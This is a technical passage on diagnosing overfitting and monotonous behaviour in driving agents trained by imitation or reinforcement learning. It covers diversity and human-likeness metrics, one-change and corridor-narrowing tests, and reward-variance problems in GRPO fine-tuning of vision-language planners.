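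The researchers saved 150 snapshots of the policy during each training run and discarded those that succeeded in fewer than 90% of scenes. They then chose 50 policies, starting with a random one and repeatedly adding the snapshot that lay farthest from those already chosen. In one version, training also rewarded policies for acting differently from others training at the same time. The largest experiment began with 14,400 snapshots for each version:

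| How the 50 policies were chosen | Success | Inter-policy diversity (m) | Overall diversity (m, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.6% | 1.48 | 3.25 |
| Farthest apart | 92.9% | 2.90 | 2.39 |
| Farthest apart, with the reward for acting differently | 93.2% | 3.18 | 2.46 |

Some of the rise in inter-policy diversity is automatic, because the selection rule favours policies that are far apart. The improvement in overall diversity is stronger evidence, since the rule doesn't use the reference set. The plotted drives also differed greatly in how their speed changed. With random selection, increasing the number of snapshots from 300 to 14,400 raised inter-policy diversity only from 1.32 to 1.48 metres. The reward for acting differently reduced the number of snapshots that passed the 90% test from 3,926 to 1,236.

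In a second experiment, where the oncoming cars could react, the researchers chose ten policies from 24,000 candidates. In one scene, six of the ten appeared to yield, two made a wide detour to let the other car pass, and two didn't yield at all.

These results don't show how any of the policies would drive in unseen scenes. The 50 test scenes were 50 sets of starting positions for the same turn, and training had also varied the starting positions. The table includes no new road layout, and in the main experiment the other cars couldn't see the agent. Inter-policy diversity can also be high even if every policy drives monotonously, since each of the 50 could hold its own steady speed wherever it went. For an engineer who suspects a single agent of overfitting, the useful part is the distance formula, which can be applied to that agent's own drives.

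*Text-to-Drive* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also trained a separate policy for each driving style. A language model wrote the style descriptions, such as "rolling stop at intersection", and the reward code for each. The researchers measured variety with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between trajectories, over 30 random seeds for each road type. At an intersection, their six policies scored 0.185. Six policies that chose actions at random scored 0.120, and six from DIAYN, a method designed to learn distinct skills without a task reward, scored 0.011.

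People then watched the drives to check whether the described behaviour had appeared. At the intersection, it appeared in 57% to 93% of drives, depending on the description, while collision rates ranged from 13% to 43%. These checks are more informative than the divergence, because collisions would have raised the divergence too.

### Comparison with human driving

Human recordings can help to show whether an agent's variety is of the right kind. The best-known method is the Waymo Sim Agents benchmark, which scores simulated traffic against recorded traffic. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page defines speed as the size of the change in position at each step, and linear acceleration as the change in that speed. With steps of Δt = 0.1 seconds,

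speed_t = ‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖ / Δt,

acceleration_t = (speed_{t+1} − speed_t) / Δt.

Such differences magnify small errors. A single position 5 cm too far forward adds 0.5 m/s to one speed, subtracts 0.5 m/s from the next and produces a false deceleration of 10 m/s². Waymo now uses smoother estimates. The benchmark measures turning the same way, with angular speed and angular acceleration.

For each recorded scene, the software simulates the next eight seconds 32 times and builds a histogram of each feature. It then looks up how probable the recorded human's values are under that histogram. The score for one feature is

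m = exp(average of log p_t),

where p_t is the probability that the histogram gives to the human's value at step t. Suppose a human drove the four scenes of the example at 10, 9, 7 and 6 m/s. With bins 1 m/s wide, the erratic agent gives each of these speeds a probability of 25% and scores 0.25. The adaptive agent scores 0.75. An agent that always drove at 8 m/s would score close to zero, so this measure penalises both random and monotonous speeds.

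Montali and colleagues tested a baseline with no variety, in which every road user keeps its last recorded speed and heading. It scored 0.074 for speed, while the best learned model scored 0.445. The recorded drives scored only 0.561, because the method pools all the time steps of a drive and so spreads the probability over every speed the human used. One learned model scored 0.233 for speed with varied samples and 0.202 with 32 copies of its most probable drive. Some variety within a scene therefore helps when the human's choice is uncertain.

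Pooling the time steps also hides timing errors. A car that brakes in the first two seconds can get the same speed score as one that brakes in the last two, so the score may not distinguish an agent that reacts to traffic from one that repeats a memorised slowdown. Cornelisse identifies this problem and several others in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. Motion features make up only 20% of the combined score, while collisions and leaving the road make up half. A small change in a value can move it into another bin and cause a large jump in probability. Each scene has only one recorded human, so an agent that makes a different but equally sensible choice loses points.

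An agent that stands still matches a parked car's speed perfectly, but that match isn't evidence of how well it drives. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore excludes vehicles that don't move, in addition to applying the benchmark's own filter, for a cleaner evaluation. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. The 2025 version added a check for running red lights, so its combined scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

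In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used this realism measure alongside the success rate. They first trained a policy to copy human drivers in Boston. Then they adapted it to Singapore through self-play on a map of the city, with a penalty for straying too far from the Boston policy. They tested it on 800 held-out recordings of Singapore traffic from the same district as the training maps, so only the traffic was new.

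| Policy | Success | Combined realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Boston policy, not adapted | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Adapted versions with the best trade-offs | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |

The first two rows have nearly the same combined score, although one of these policies never changes speed. The components are more informative. During the adaptation, the score for staying on the road rose from about 0.55 to over 0.87, while the score for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. The agent became much better at driving in Singapore, but its speeds and movements became less like a human driver's. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing scores across cities, because the recorded human drives scored 0.831 in Boston and 0.858 in Singapore.

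*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* shows even more clearly that a higher realism score doesn't imply a higher success rate. In 10,000 held-out scenes with replayed human traffic, a policy trained by self-play alone reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road 96.7% of the time, compared with 65.4% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. But the imitation model scored higher on realism, 0.755 against 0.680.

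The study also measures the policy's distance from the recorded human separately along the direction of travel and to the side. For the self-play policy, these distances were 13.3 and 2.4 metres. It took roughly the human's path but drove it far too fast, finishing in 38 steps on average. Adding a penalty for departing from a policy trained to imitate a small amount of human driving cut the two errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres, and drives then took 64 steps. The self-play policy still succeeded on held-out scenes, so speeds unlike a human's are weak evidence of overfitting.

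### A minimal set of measures

Five results, each calculated separately for training and held-out scenes, are enough for a first diagnosis:

| Result | What to report |
|---|---|
| Success | Success rate and the reasons for failure |
| Speed variance | The within-scene and between-scene terms, at a fixed landmark |
| Path variance | The same two terms for sideways offset |
| Maneuvers | Required against actual maneuvers, with the entropy |
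| Match to a reference driver | Root-mean-square difference in scene averages |

If recordings of human driving exist, a human can serve as the reference driver. That driver's between-scene variance shows how much variety the scenes require. The report should also state whether the agent sampled its actions and how the calculations treated failed drives.

A reasonable starting point is 100 training scenes and 100 held-out scenes with ten drives in each, or 2,000 drives. Averaging ten drives per scene reduces the noise variance in each scene's average to a tenth of the within-scene variance. Published studies range from five simulations per scene in *BITS* to 32 in Waymo's work.

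The number of scenes has the largest effect on the precision of the between-scene variance, because each scene contributes only one average to it. If the scene averages follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the 95% interval for their variance with 100 scenes runs from 23% below the estimate to 35% above it. In the invented example, which has four scenes, the adaptive agent's between-scene variance is 3.1 by the sample formula, and the interval runs from about 1 to 43. Maneuver shares are also uncertain. If the agent changes lanes in 5 of 100 scenes, with one drive counted from each, the margin of error on that 5% share is about 4 percentage points either way.

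Where the distribution isn't bell-shaped, the engineer can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The software draws 100 scenes at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each scene's ten drives have to stay together in the resampling, because drives through the same scene aren't independent.

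The same procedure gives an interval for the difference between training and held-out scenes. Suppose the agent's between-scene speed variance falls from 2.3 in training to 0.8 on held-out scenes. If the reference driver's variance also falls, from 2.5 to 0.9, the held-out scenes require less variety in speed. If it stays at 2.5, the agent has stopped adjusting its speed to the scene.

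## Finding out why an agent drives uniformly

An agent may take a left turn, a motorway merge and a roadworks site at the same speed because it has memorised one way of driving, because its reward is highest at that speed, or because the test scenes don't require any other speed. Each cause needs a different fix, and an engineer can check for most of them with existing logs and a few extra runs.

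### Causes and checks

| Possible cause | Check | The cause is unlikely if |
|---|---|---|
| Easy or similar test scenes | Run a reference driver on the same scenes | The reference driver's speeds and paths vary much more between scenes than the agent's |
| Traffic rules that leave one sensible action | Change the rule, for instance by turning a red light green | The agent drives the same way although it could now do better |
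| A reward for one speed | Apply the agent's reward to the reference driver's logs | The reference driver's more varied drives earn a higher return |
| General caution | Put a stopped car in the agent's lane | The agent doesn't slow down |
| Undertraining | Compare saved versions of the policy from late in training | The agent succeeds in nearly all its training scenes and has stopped improving |
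| Memorised maneuvers | Change one feature that should alter the drive | The path or speed changes as it should |

Uniform driving can have several causes at once, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. For example, an agent whose reward favours driving at 15 m/s may also have memorised the junctions it trained on.

The reward check needs no new drives by the agent, because software can apply the reward formula to any driver's log. Under the highway reward described earlier, a car that slows from 15 to 10 m/s for a bend earns 0.13 per step instead of 1.0. If the reference driver slows for bends and earns less than the agent, the agent is doing what it is rewarded for. Training on more roads won't change that if the car can take their bends at 15 m/s.

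Caution is harder to separate from memorisation. A policy that ignores the traffic around it can still avoid most collisions by driving slowly wherever traffic is common, and it will score well on some benchmarks.

### Test scenes that need no reaction to traffic

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, measured how well a planner can score without seeing the current traffic. They started from DrivoR, a camera-based planner trained on recordings, and replaced its current camera images with stored views from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These views show the road layout and give hints of how busy the place usually is, but contain no information about current traffic. The planner still received the car's own speed and acceleration and a navigation command.

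They tested it on the first version of NAVSIM, which scores a single four-second plan while the other road users replay their recorded movements:

| Input in addition to the car's own motion and the command | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 |
| Stored views of the place | 91.1 |
| A detailed map | 86.6 |
| None | 72.9 |

The planner with stored views drove more cautiously, especially where dense traffic was likely. Its progress score fell from 90.0 to 86.0, while its score for avoiding at-fault collisions hardly changed, from 99.0 to 98.3.

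A benchmark can reward such driving because the car's initial motion partly predicts what the human driver did next. Suppose the recorded driver was approaching a queue at 8 m/s and already braking at 2 m/s². A planner that receives those two numbers and keeps braking at the same rate will stop after four seconds and 16 metres, just as the human did, even with no information about the queue. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes where their planner stopped at a crosswalk or red light, and in most of them the car was already braking when the plan began. A four-second test also favours slow driving, because a slower car meets fewer other road users in that time and loses only some progress.

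The stored views were much less useful on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop CARLA routes on which the car starts from a standstill. The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, was 34.7 with stored views and 61.0 with cameras. The planner without cameras completed 21 routes without an infraction, including all five of a type in which another car merges from a motorway ramp. It succeeded on those five because it always slowed down before the merge. A habit tied to a location can therefore pass a closed-loop test if the hazard always appears in the same place.

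On RealEngine, a simulator built from real scenes, the researchers also tested the planner with artificially inserted cars. It scored 28.1 with stored views and 53.8 with cameras. Long drives alone were not enough to expose this difference. On HUGSIM, another simulator built from real scenes, drives lasted up to 56 seconds but mostly followed straight routes, and the scores were close (32.2 with stored views and 36.4 with cameras).

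Löwens and colleagues then tested whether the ordinary camera planner's score depended on memorising places seen in training. When they retrained it without Pittsburgh, its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Retraining without two CARLA towns left the driving score in those towns almost unchanged (61.0 and 61.2). They conclude that location overfitting is unlikely to be the main explanation. However, when Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test on original recordings, the score fell by about 11 points, so the question remains open.

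Either way, testing a planner in a city held out from training doesn't force it to attend to traffic, because it can still use the road layout and continue the car's initial motion.

An engineer can run a simpler version of this check by deleting other road users from the agent's observations while leaving them in the simulator. If the score barely falls, the test doesn't require the agent to react to them, and uniform driving on it is weak evidence of a fault. A large fall is harder to interpret, since the agent may be driving badly only because such observations are new to it. Löwens and colleagues avoided this problem by training their planner further on the stored views.

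### Changing one feature

The most direct test for memorisation is to take a scene the agent drives well, change one feature that should alter its driving, and check whether the driving changes. This test relies on what software testers call a metamorphic relation, a rule for how an output should change when the input changes. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a factorial program. If it returns r for n, it should return r × (n + 1) for n + 1, and a tester can check this without knowing r in advance. The paper adapts the idea to reinforcement learning by relating changes in the state to changes in the action.

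In driving, this means the tester doesn't need to know the ideal speed for a scene. One relation in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) is that a car should slow down when the tester adds a vehicle in front of it. Another is that a car avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when the tester adds more road users. That is reasonable only if the added road users stay out of the car's way, since otherwise a justified swerve would count as a fault. Writing the expected response for a particular scene is safer than relying on a general rule.

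A second change that should not affect the planned path provides a control. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removes a pedestrian from a recorded scene and measures how far the planned path moves, then measures it again with the pedestrian present and the lighting changed. If the policy uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting, the path should move much further when the pedestrian is removed. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in all the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the relit ones. This suggests the edits mostly worked, which is worth confirming before attributing the result to the policy.

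*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) challenges the practice of inspecting a network's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each input, to judge which inputs matter. For its reference measure of what matters, it removes objects from CARLA scenes one at a time and records how the driving changes.

### Five changes and their expected responses

The expected response has to be on paper before the test, because almost any change in driving can look sensible afterwards.

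| Feature | Change | Expected response | Sign of a memorised maneuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start position | 0.5 m to either side, 3° of heading, 1 m/s of speed | The car returns to its usual path and speed before the junction | The error persists or grows |
| Obstacle position | Move a parked van 10 m along the road, then into the opposite lane | The swerve starts 10 m later, then disappears | The swerve stays where it was |
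| Gap width | Narrow the gap between two parked cars until it closes | The car slows, and stops once the gap is too narrow | The same path and speed at every width |
| Traffic timing | Delay the oncoming cars by 2, 4 and 6 seconds | The car crosses in a safe gap each time | The same speed profile every time |
| Route | Ask for a left turn, a right turn and straight on at one junction | The car follows each instruction and slows for the turns | The same path, or the same speed on all three |

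The engineer first runs the agent several times in the unchanged scene. If it doesn't succeed in at least, say, nine drives out of ten, a failure after the change means little. These drives also show how much the driving varies by chance. If the lowest speed on the approach has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and the engineer compares ten drives before the change with ten after it, a difference of up to about 0.26 m/s between the two averages could be noise.

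Moving an obstacle several times by small amounts is more informative than moving it once by a large amount. Suppose the engineer moves the van by 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres, and the swerve begins 40.1, 44.8, 50.2, 54.9 and 60.0 metres along the route. A line fitted to these points has a slope of about 1.0, so the swerve follows the van. If the swerve began at 40.0, 40.2, 39.9, 40.1 and 40.0 metres, the slope would be about zero, and the agent would be swerving at a fixed place wherever the van was.

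A slope in between suggests a mixture of cues. Suppose, as in the warehouse example, that a policy starts its swerve when αx + (1 − α)y reaches a set value, where x is now the distance to the van and y the distance to a building beside it. If the van moves by Δ and the building stays put, the swerve moves by αΔ, so the slope equals α. Real networks aren't this simple, but a slope of 0.4 would still be a warning that the policy may be relying on something besides the van.

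Traffic timing needs more care because the right response can change abruptly. In the left turn described earlier, the oncoming cars reached the crossing point after 5 and 7 seconds, and the agent that had memorised its approach arrived after 9. If the cars are delayed by 6 seconds, they arrive after 11 and 13. A driver who holds 10 m/s for 40 metres and then brakes to 4 m/s can reach the crossing point after 6 seconds and clear it well before they arrive. The memorising agent still arrives after 9 seconds, two seconds ahead of the first car, and may well get across. That would count as a success, so the engineer has to compare speed profiles as well as collisions.

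The altered scene must also be possible to drive. A reference driver can help check this, but measuring the scene is more reliable, as one of the corridor experiments below shows.

### PlanT 2.0

Gerstenecker and colleagues applied this kind of test to PlanT 2.0, the planner that copies a rule-based expert in CARLA. It planned a swerve around roadworks even after the researchers had moved them out of its lane.

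In another test, the researchers varied the car's distance from a roadworks obstacle. From a moderate distance, the planner planned a correct path into the next lane. When they moved the car closer, it needed to steer more sharply, but the planner produced much the same gradual lane change, which now ran into the obstacle. The expert's lane changes in the training data were nearly all alike, and the researchers conclude that the planner had mainly memorised them.

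They also raised the speed limit from 50 to 100 and 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, and the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner doesn't receive the car's speed and appears to have used the speed limit as a substitute. A slow car on a fast road might therefore brake too late.

The held-out results are consistent with these experiments. On 20 long routes in CARLA's Town13, the planner's normalised driving score was 28.6, compared with 61.6 for the expert and 13.4 for a version of the planner trained without Town13 data. But Town13 supplied almost 40% of the training data, and the researchers replaced it by repeating data from other towns. The second version's training data was therefore less varied, so the 15.2-point drop can't be attributed to the unfamiliar town alone. Training a third version with the Town13 data, but without an equally large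 share of the data from other towns, would help to separate the two effects.

Editing the inputs shows only the plan at one moment. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested complete drives on 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but only one contains an unfamiliar change. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the unchanged routes. PlanT 2.0's fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. The success rate of a rule-based expert adapted to the new scenes dropped only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the altered routes were not much harder for a driver that could recognise what was in them.

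The reliance on traffic cones reappeared in these drives. Removing the cones but leaving the large warning sign cut PlanT 2.0's combined score for driving and success from 100 to 0. A single mailbox on the centre line, placed much like a cone, triggered a full swerve even though it didn't block the car's path, so counting swerves would have made this planner look responsive.

Some of these faults depend on copying an expert. A reward-trained agent has no standard lane change to imitate and can discover sharper ones by trial and error, but only if training sometimes starts it close to an obstacle or its own mistakes put it there. It can also learn to rely on cones, because if cones stand beside every blocked lane in training, reacting to the cones earns as much reward as reacting to the obstruction. The tests work on any policy, however it was trained.

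### The same test on reinforcement-learning agents

The largest set of one-change tests on agents trained by reinforcement learning comes from Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained or downloaded agents for the ordinary games and tested them on altered versions, most of which are easier for people. Using easier versions removes the main ambiguity in a held-out test, which is whether the score fell because the task got harder.

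In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Stopping all the cars makes crossing trivial, yet it cut a PPO agent's score from 31 to about 8 and a DQN agent's from 27 to 0. Both agents must have relied on the moving traffic for something other than avoiding cars. An agent trained with another algorithm, IMPALA, improved slightly, from 33 to 35, so the failure isn't inevitable.

Such a dependence can arise in Pong because the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from that paddle. When the researchers made the opponent stand still after each return, the PPO agent went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. Maps of the pixels that influence such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which seems sensible, so the maps don't reveal the fault.

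In a separate study, human players' scores rose on 13 of 15 altered games. The agents had trained with sticky actions, which had also failed to prevent memorisation in the maze experiments. The Atari results don't measure how often driving agents fail in this way, but they show that reward alone doesn't rule it out.

Fewer tests of this kind have been published on reward-trained driving planners. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) edits a planner's internal predictions of where nearby vehicles will go without changing the scene. In one example, a planner trained by reinforcement learning changed its path when the edit placed two vehicles on it, and in two others it slowed down. These are individual cases without success rates, but they show that such a planner can take traffic into account. The method could also help locate a fault. If an agent ignores a real van but reacts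 when the van appears in its internal prediction, the problem is probably in how it perceives or predicts traffic.

### Narrowing a corridor

Changing a scene only once can miss the point at which an agent's behaviour should switch, so Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, varied one measured feature in small steps. In their main CARLA scene, they narrowed the corridor between two parked cars in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to fully closed. The agent's car is 1.84 metres wide, and they classed any corridor under 2.30 metres as blocked to allow for mirrors and clearance. They ran each agent three times at each width.

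They then estimated two probabilities at each width: that the agent attempts the passage (commitment) and that it gets through without contact (competence). Where the results are mixed, they fit an S-shaped curve,

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*))),

where x is the width and x* is the width at which the probability reaches one half. They call x* the boundary.

| Agent | Commitment boundary | Competence boundary | Stops in blocked corridors |
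|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 of 12 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 of 12 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 of 12 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 of 12 |
| BridgeDrive | None: attempts every width | 2.90 m | 0 of 12 |
| SimLingo | None: attempts every width | 3.38 m | 0 of 12 |

All the agents below the expert learned from recordings. BridgeDrive and SimLingo made the same decision at every gap width, even when the parked cars touched, and BridgeDrive pushed one of the cars as far as 55 metres. Of the three versions of PlanT 2.0, one stopped in 3 of its 12 blocked runs and the other two stopped in none.

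A flat commitment curve isn't always a fault. In another scene, a vending machine and two street barriers narrowed the road to between 2.32 and 3.06 metres. Every width was passable, and every learned agent correctly attempted all of them.

How an agent responds to one feature is also weak evidence of how it responds to others. Bulat and colleagues had the agents turn left across oncoming cars and varied the time between them. In the 29 runs where the gap was too short, the expert waited 13 times, TFv6 six times and BridgeDrive three times. TF++ and HiP-AD, which nearly always stopped for a closed corridor, never waited for a gap. An engineer therefore has to test width and timing separately.

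An agent can also respond to something that happens to accompany the feature under test. TFv6 stayed behind a vending machine and two bins in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing stuck out into its lane. The researchers suspect it was reacting to the clutter. To check for this kind of effect, they placed fourteen different objects in the same position, one at a time. TFv6 passed twelve of them every time but stayed behind the vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each. Three runs per object are too few to be sure.

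The usual driving score can favour the agents that don't stop. In the blocked corridors, SimLingo averaged 52.2 by forcing its way through, while the agents that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable runs completed without contact + share of blocked runs where the agent stops).

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5, so an agent has to vary its decisions to score higher. Across the corridor and the two oncoming-traffic scenes, the expert scored 0.74, TFv6 0.60, SimLingo 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26. One version of PlanT 2.0 scored exactly 0.50 by passing cleanly whenever it could and never stopping.

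The same curves can reveal uniform behaviour that appears during training. The researchers tested a warehouse robot before and after further training, using an aisle partly blocked by stacked boxes that was not included in that training. At first, the robot stopped in all 15 blocked runs but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 passable ones. After further training of the whole network, it passed cleanly in all 35 passable runs but drove into the boxes in all 15 blocked ones, because it no longer distinguished passable gaps from blocked ones.

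The expert's failure to get through a scene does not prove that the road is blocked. In one scene, the expert hit a vending machine in all 36 runs, although at least 2.32 metres of road remained free. CARLA's results also varied between runs with identical commands and the same seed. Two such runs diverged at a collision and ended with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Each step therefore needs several runs, and testing all seven agents took about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

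### Turns from slightly different starts

Varying the start can expose a weakness in a scene the agent seems to have mastered. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) collected 269 turns from three simulators built from real driving recordings and tested six published driving models on them. On NAVSIM, four of the models had produced successful plans for 86% to 95% of turns. When all six had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 36% on average, and the best result on any simulator was 68%. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%. The models most often failed by leaving the road or hitting something beside it, and rarely by hitting other traffic.

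In the HUGSIM simulator, every turn has eight starts. Seven are 25 metres before the junction. Of these, one is unaltered, two are shifted 0.5 metres left or right, two are rotated 3° left or right, and two are 1 m/s faster or slower. The eighth is 40 metres before the junction. For most models, 23% to 41% of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. A tester who used one start per turn would have recorded only a pass or a failure for each of these turns.

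An engineer could not have predicted the failures from plots of the approach. Ten metres before the junction, the models had already corrected the changes in heading and speed, although between a fifth and a half of the sideways shift remained at the entry. Four in five starts were then within 2° of the heading of the successful drives, but two in five of those still failed. The drives separated inside the junction, and five metres past the entry the failing car was further from the human driver's heading in 82% of comparisons. An engineer should therefore look for differences after the entry as well as on the approach.

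The researchers then rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry on turns that three models normally passed. This made one model fail 3 of 17 turns, another 5 of 27 and the third 14 of 44. The direction of rotation that caused failures differed between models. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

Rotating each new plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions rescued only 3, so the direction of the correction mattered. In the rescued turns, the models were heading roughly the right way but didn't correct a small error enough.

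This fault differs from memorising a turn and ignoring the road, though both can produce the same path repeatedly. It resembles the narrow band of visited states described earlier, and more varied scenery might not fix it. Two of the six models, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, come from lines of work that add reinforcement learning after imitation. Both also failed most turns on at least two of the three simulators. But this fine-tuning scores plans made from recorded situations, so the model gets little practice with its own mistakes. An agent trained in closed loop from the start might do better.

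*D'BEAST* reports a small test of an agent trained in closed loop. The agent chooses among nine combinations of steering and pedals by looking up learned values in a table, which has an entry for each combination of seven coarse features, such as speed and distance to an obstacle. It learned partly from its own driving and partly from a rule-based teacher. Its route is a loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and the pedestrian mentioned earlier.

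The researchers tested the agent from 40 new starting poses, shifted by up to 0.5 metres sideways and 0.1 radians (about 6°) in heading. It reached the goal from 33 of them (82.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 91%), compared with 17 of the 20 poses (85%) used to decide when training could end. The rates are similar, so there is no sign that the agent depended on particular starting poses. But it could still have memorised the loop, because every test used the same one, which has no left turn. The researchers also trained the agent only once at each stage.

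The researchers also traced individual decisions back to training, which could help explain a repeated maneuver. They replayed the training log and recalculated the table without selected bad experiences, such as a collision or a wheel over the lane edge. In one case, the agent braked and steered left when it could have accelerated straight ahead. They traced the choice to training episode 435, in which accelerating straight ahead had taken the car off the road. Deleting that one experience reversed the decision.

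In 25 of the 47 decisions examined, a single bad experience was enough to change the agent's choice. Many of its choices were near ties, which a small change can tip, so this may not mean that the agent had generalised from very little. The replay is exact only for an agent that stores its values in a table. A neural network shares its weights across situations, so the effect of deleting one experience would have to be estimated.

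## Changing the training and rechecking variety and generalisation

If these checks point to overfitting, the next step is to retrain the agent with different scenes, a different reward or more exploration, and repeat the measurements. If varied driving and success on unseen roads go together, a change that increases one should usually increase the other. Few studies have measured both. Most researchers who changed the training recorded the new agent's success and crash rates, but not whether its paths and speeds had become more varied.

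### Planners whose sampled plans are nearly identical

*Devil is in Narrow Policy* is an exception. It studies planners built on vision-language models, which learn first from recorded drives and then from reward. For each scene, the researchers sampled eight four-second plans and measured the average distance between their endpoints. This was 0.20 metres for Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model trained here to imitate drivers, and 0.33 metres for ReCogDrive, which had already undergone a round of reinforcement learning. A car at 10 m/s covers 40 metres in four seconds, so the eight plans were practically the same.

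The paper argues that a planner this narrow can't learn much from reward. The argument concerns GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for the second stage of training. GRPO samples a group of plans for one scene and compares each plan's reward with the rest of the group. The result is the plan's advantage, which sets how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that plan:

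Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ξ).

Here Rᵢ is the reward of plan i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ξ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every plan earns the same reward, then Rᵢ = μ for all of them, so every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the update. The update then depends only on a penalty for departing from the imitation policy, which pulls the planner back towards the narrow policy it started with.

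This holds for rewards that are exactly equal. The paper extends it to rewards that are nearly equal, and that step is weaker. Suppose half the plans earn μ + δ and the other half μ − δ. Then σ = δ, and the advantages are

±δ / (δ + ξ).

With δ = 0.001 and ξ = 0.000001, the advantages are ±0.999, almost the same as if the rewards had differed a hundred times as much. Dividing by σ removes the size of the differences, so the advantages are close to zero only when δ is tiny compared with ξ. Exact ties do occur, because a plan that leaves the road scores zero on NAVSIM. If all eight plans leave the road, their advantages are all zero and the planner learns nothing from their rewards.

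Similar plans don't always get similar rewards, either. Two plans that end 20 centimetres apart can score very differently if one crosses the edge of the road, and two quite different routes can score the same.

The researchers' own planner, Curious-VLA, changes both stages of training. For the imitation stage, they picked 12,000 difficult segments from about 103,000 and generated alternative plans by perturbing ReCogDrive's random inputs, keeping only those that passed the benchmark's safety checks. A planner with a spread of 33 centimetres could therefore produce varied plans when sampled differently. They also rescaled the positions at each future time step separately, because positions four seconds ahead vary far more than positions half a second ahead and would otherwise dominate training.

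For the reinforcement stage, they dropped scenes in which all the plans would probably get the same result. If one plan succeeds with probability p, all G plans in a group succeed or all fail with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For eight plans, this probability is 66% when p = 0.95 but less than 1% when p = 0.5. The researchers kept a scene only if the probability was below a threshold and the measured rewards were spread about as widely as expected from p. They also reshaped the reward to exaggerate the differences between mediocre and good plans.

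| Planner | Spread of endpoints | Score on training scenes | Score on test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, imitation only | 0.20 m | 90.7 | 83.9 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.33 m | 91.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with alternative plans | 0.38 m | 90.7 | 85.2 |
| The same, with rescaled positions | 0.80 m | 91.3 | 87.6 |
| Curious-VLA (the same, plus reinforcement learning) | 1.42 m | 91.6 | 90.3 |

The planner with the widest spread has the best test score and the smallest gap between training and test scores, about 1.3 points. But the gaps are rough estimates, because the training scores are averages over eight plans on a subset of scenes and the test scores come from separate experiments. ReCogDrive also complicates the pattern, because its gap is about as small but its spread is less than a quarter as wide. In the test-set comparison, adding the alternative plans without rescaling lowered the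 score from 85.6 to 85.2, so extra variety didn't help by itself there.

Another result fits poorly with the paper's explanation. When the researchers chose scenes for reinforcement learning by difficulty instead of by varied rewards, the test score fell to 35.2, and they report similar drops with random scenes and with the full training set. They attribute this to vanishing advantages. But if the advantages had vanished, the planner should have stayed close to its imitation-stage score of 87.6. Instead it made more progress along the road than any other version but stayed on the road in only 44% of scenes, so something was changing the policy a great deal. GRPO may have magnified trivial differences between near-identical plans, though the researchers didn't test this.

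All these figures describe variety within a scene, among plans made at a single moment in a recording. No simulated car drove the routes.

### Traffic that requires a reaction

*Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of training traffic in a motorway simulator. In the free-flow scenes, rule-based cars started with random speeds and spacing, then drove on their own. The targeted scenes set up particular interactions, such as a car cutting in or braking ahead, and varied their details across 24 scenario types. Each training set had about 800 scenes. The agent, TRAVL, scores roughly 10,000 candidate trajectories at every decision and follows the start of the best one.

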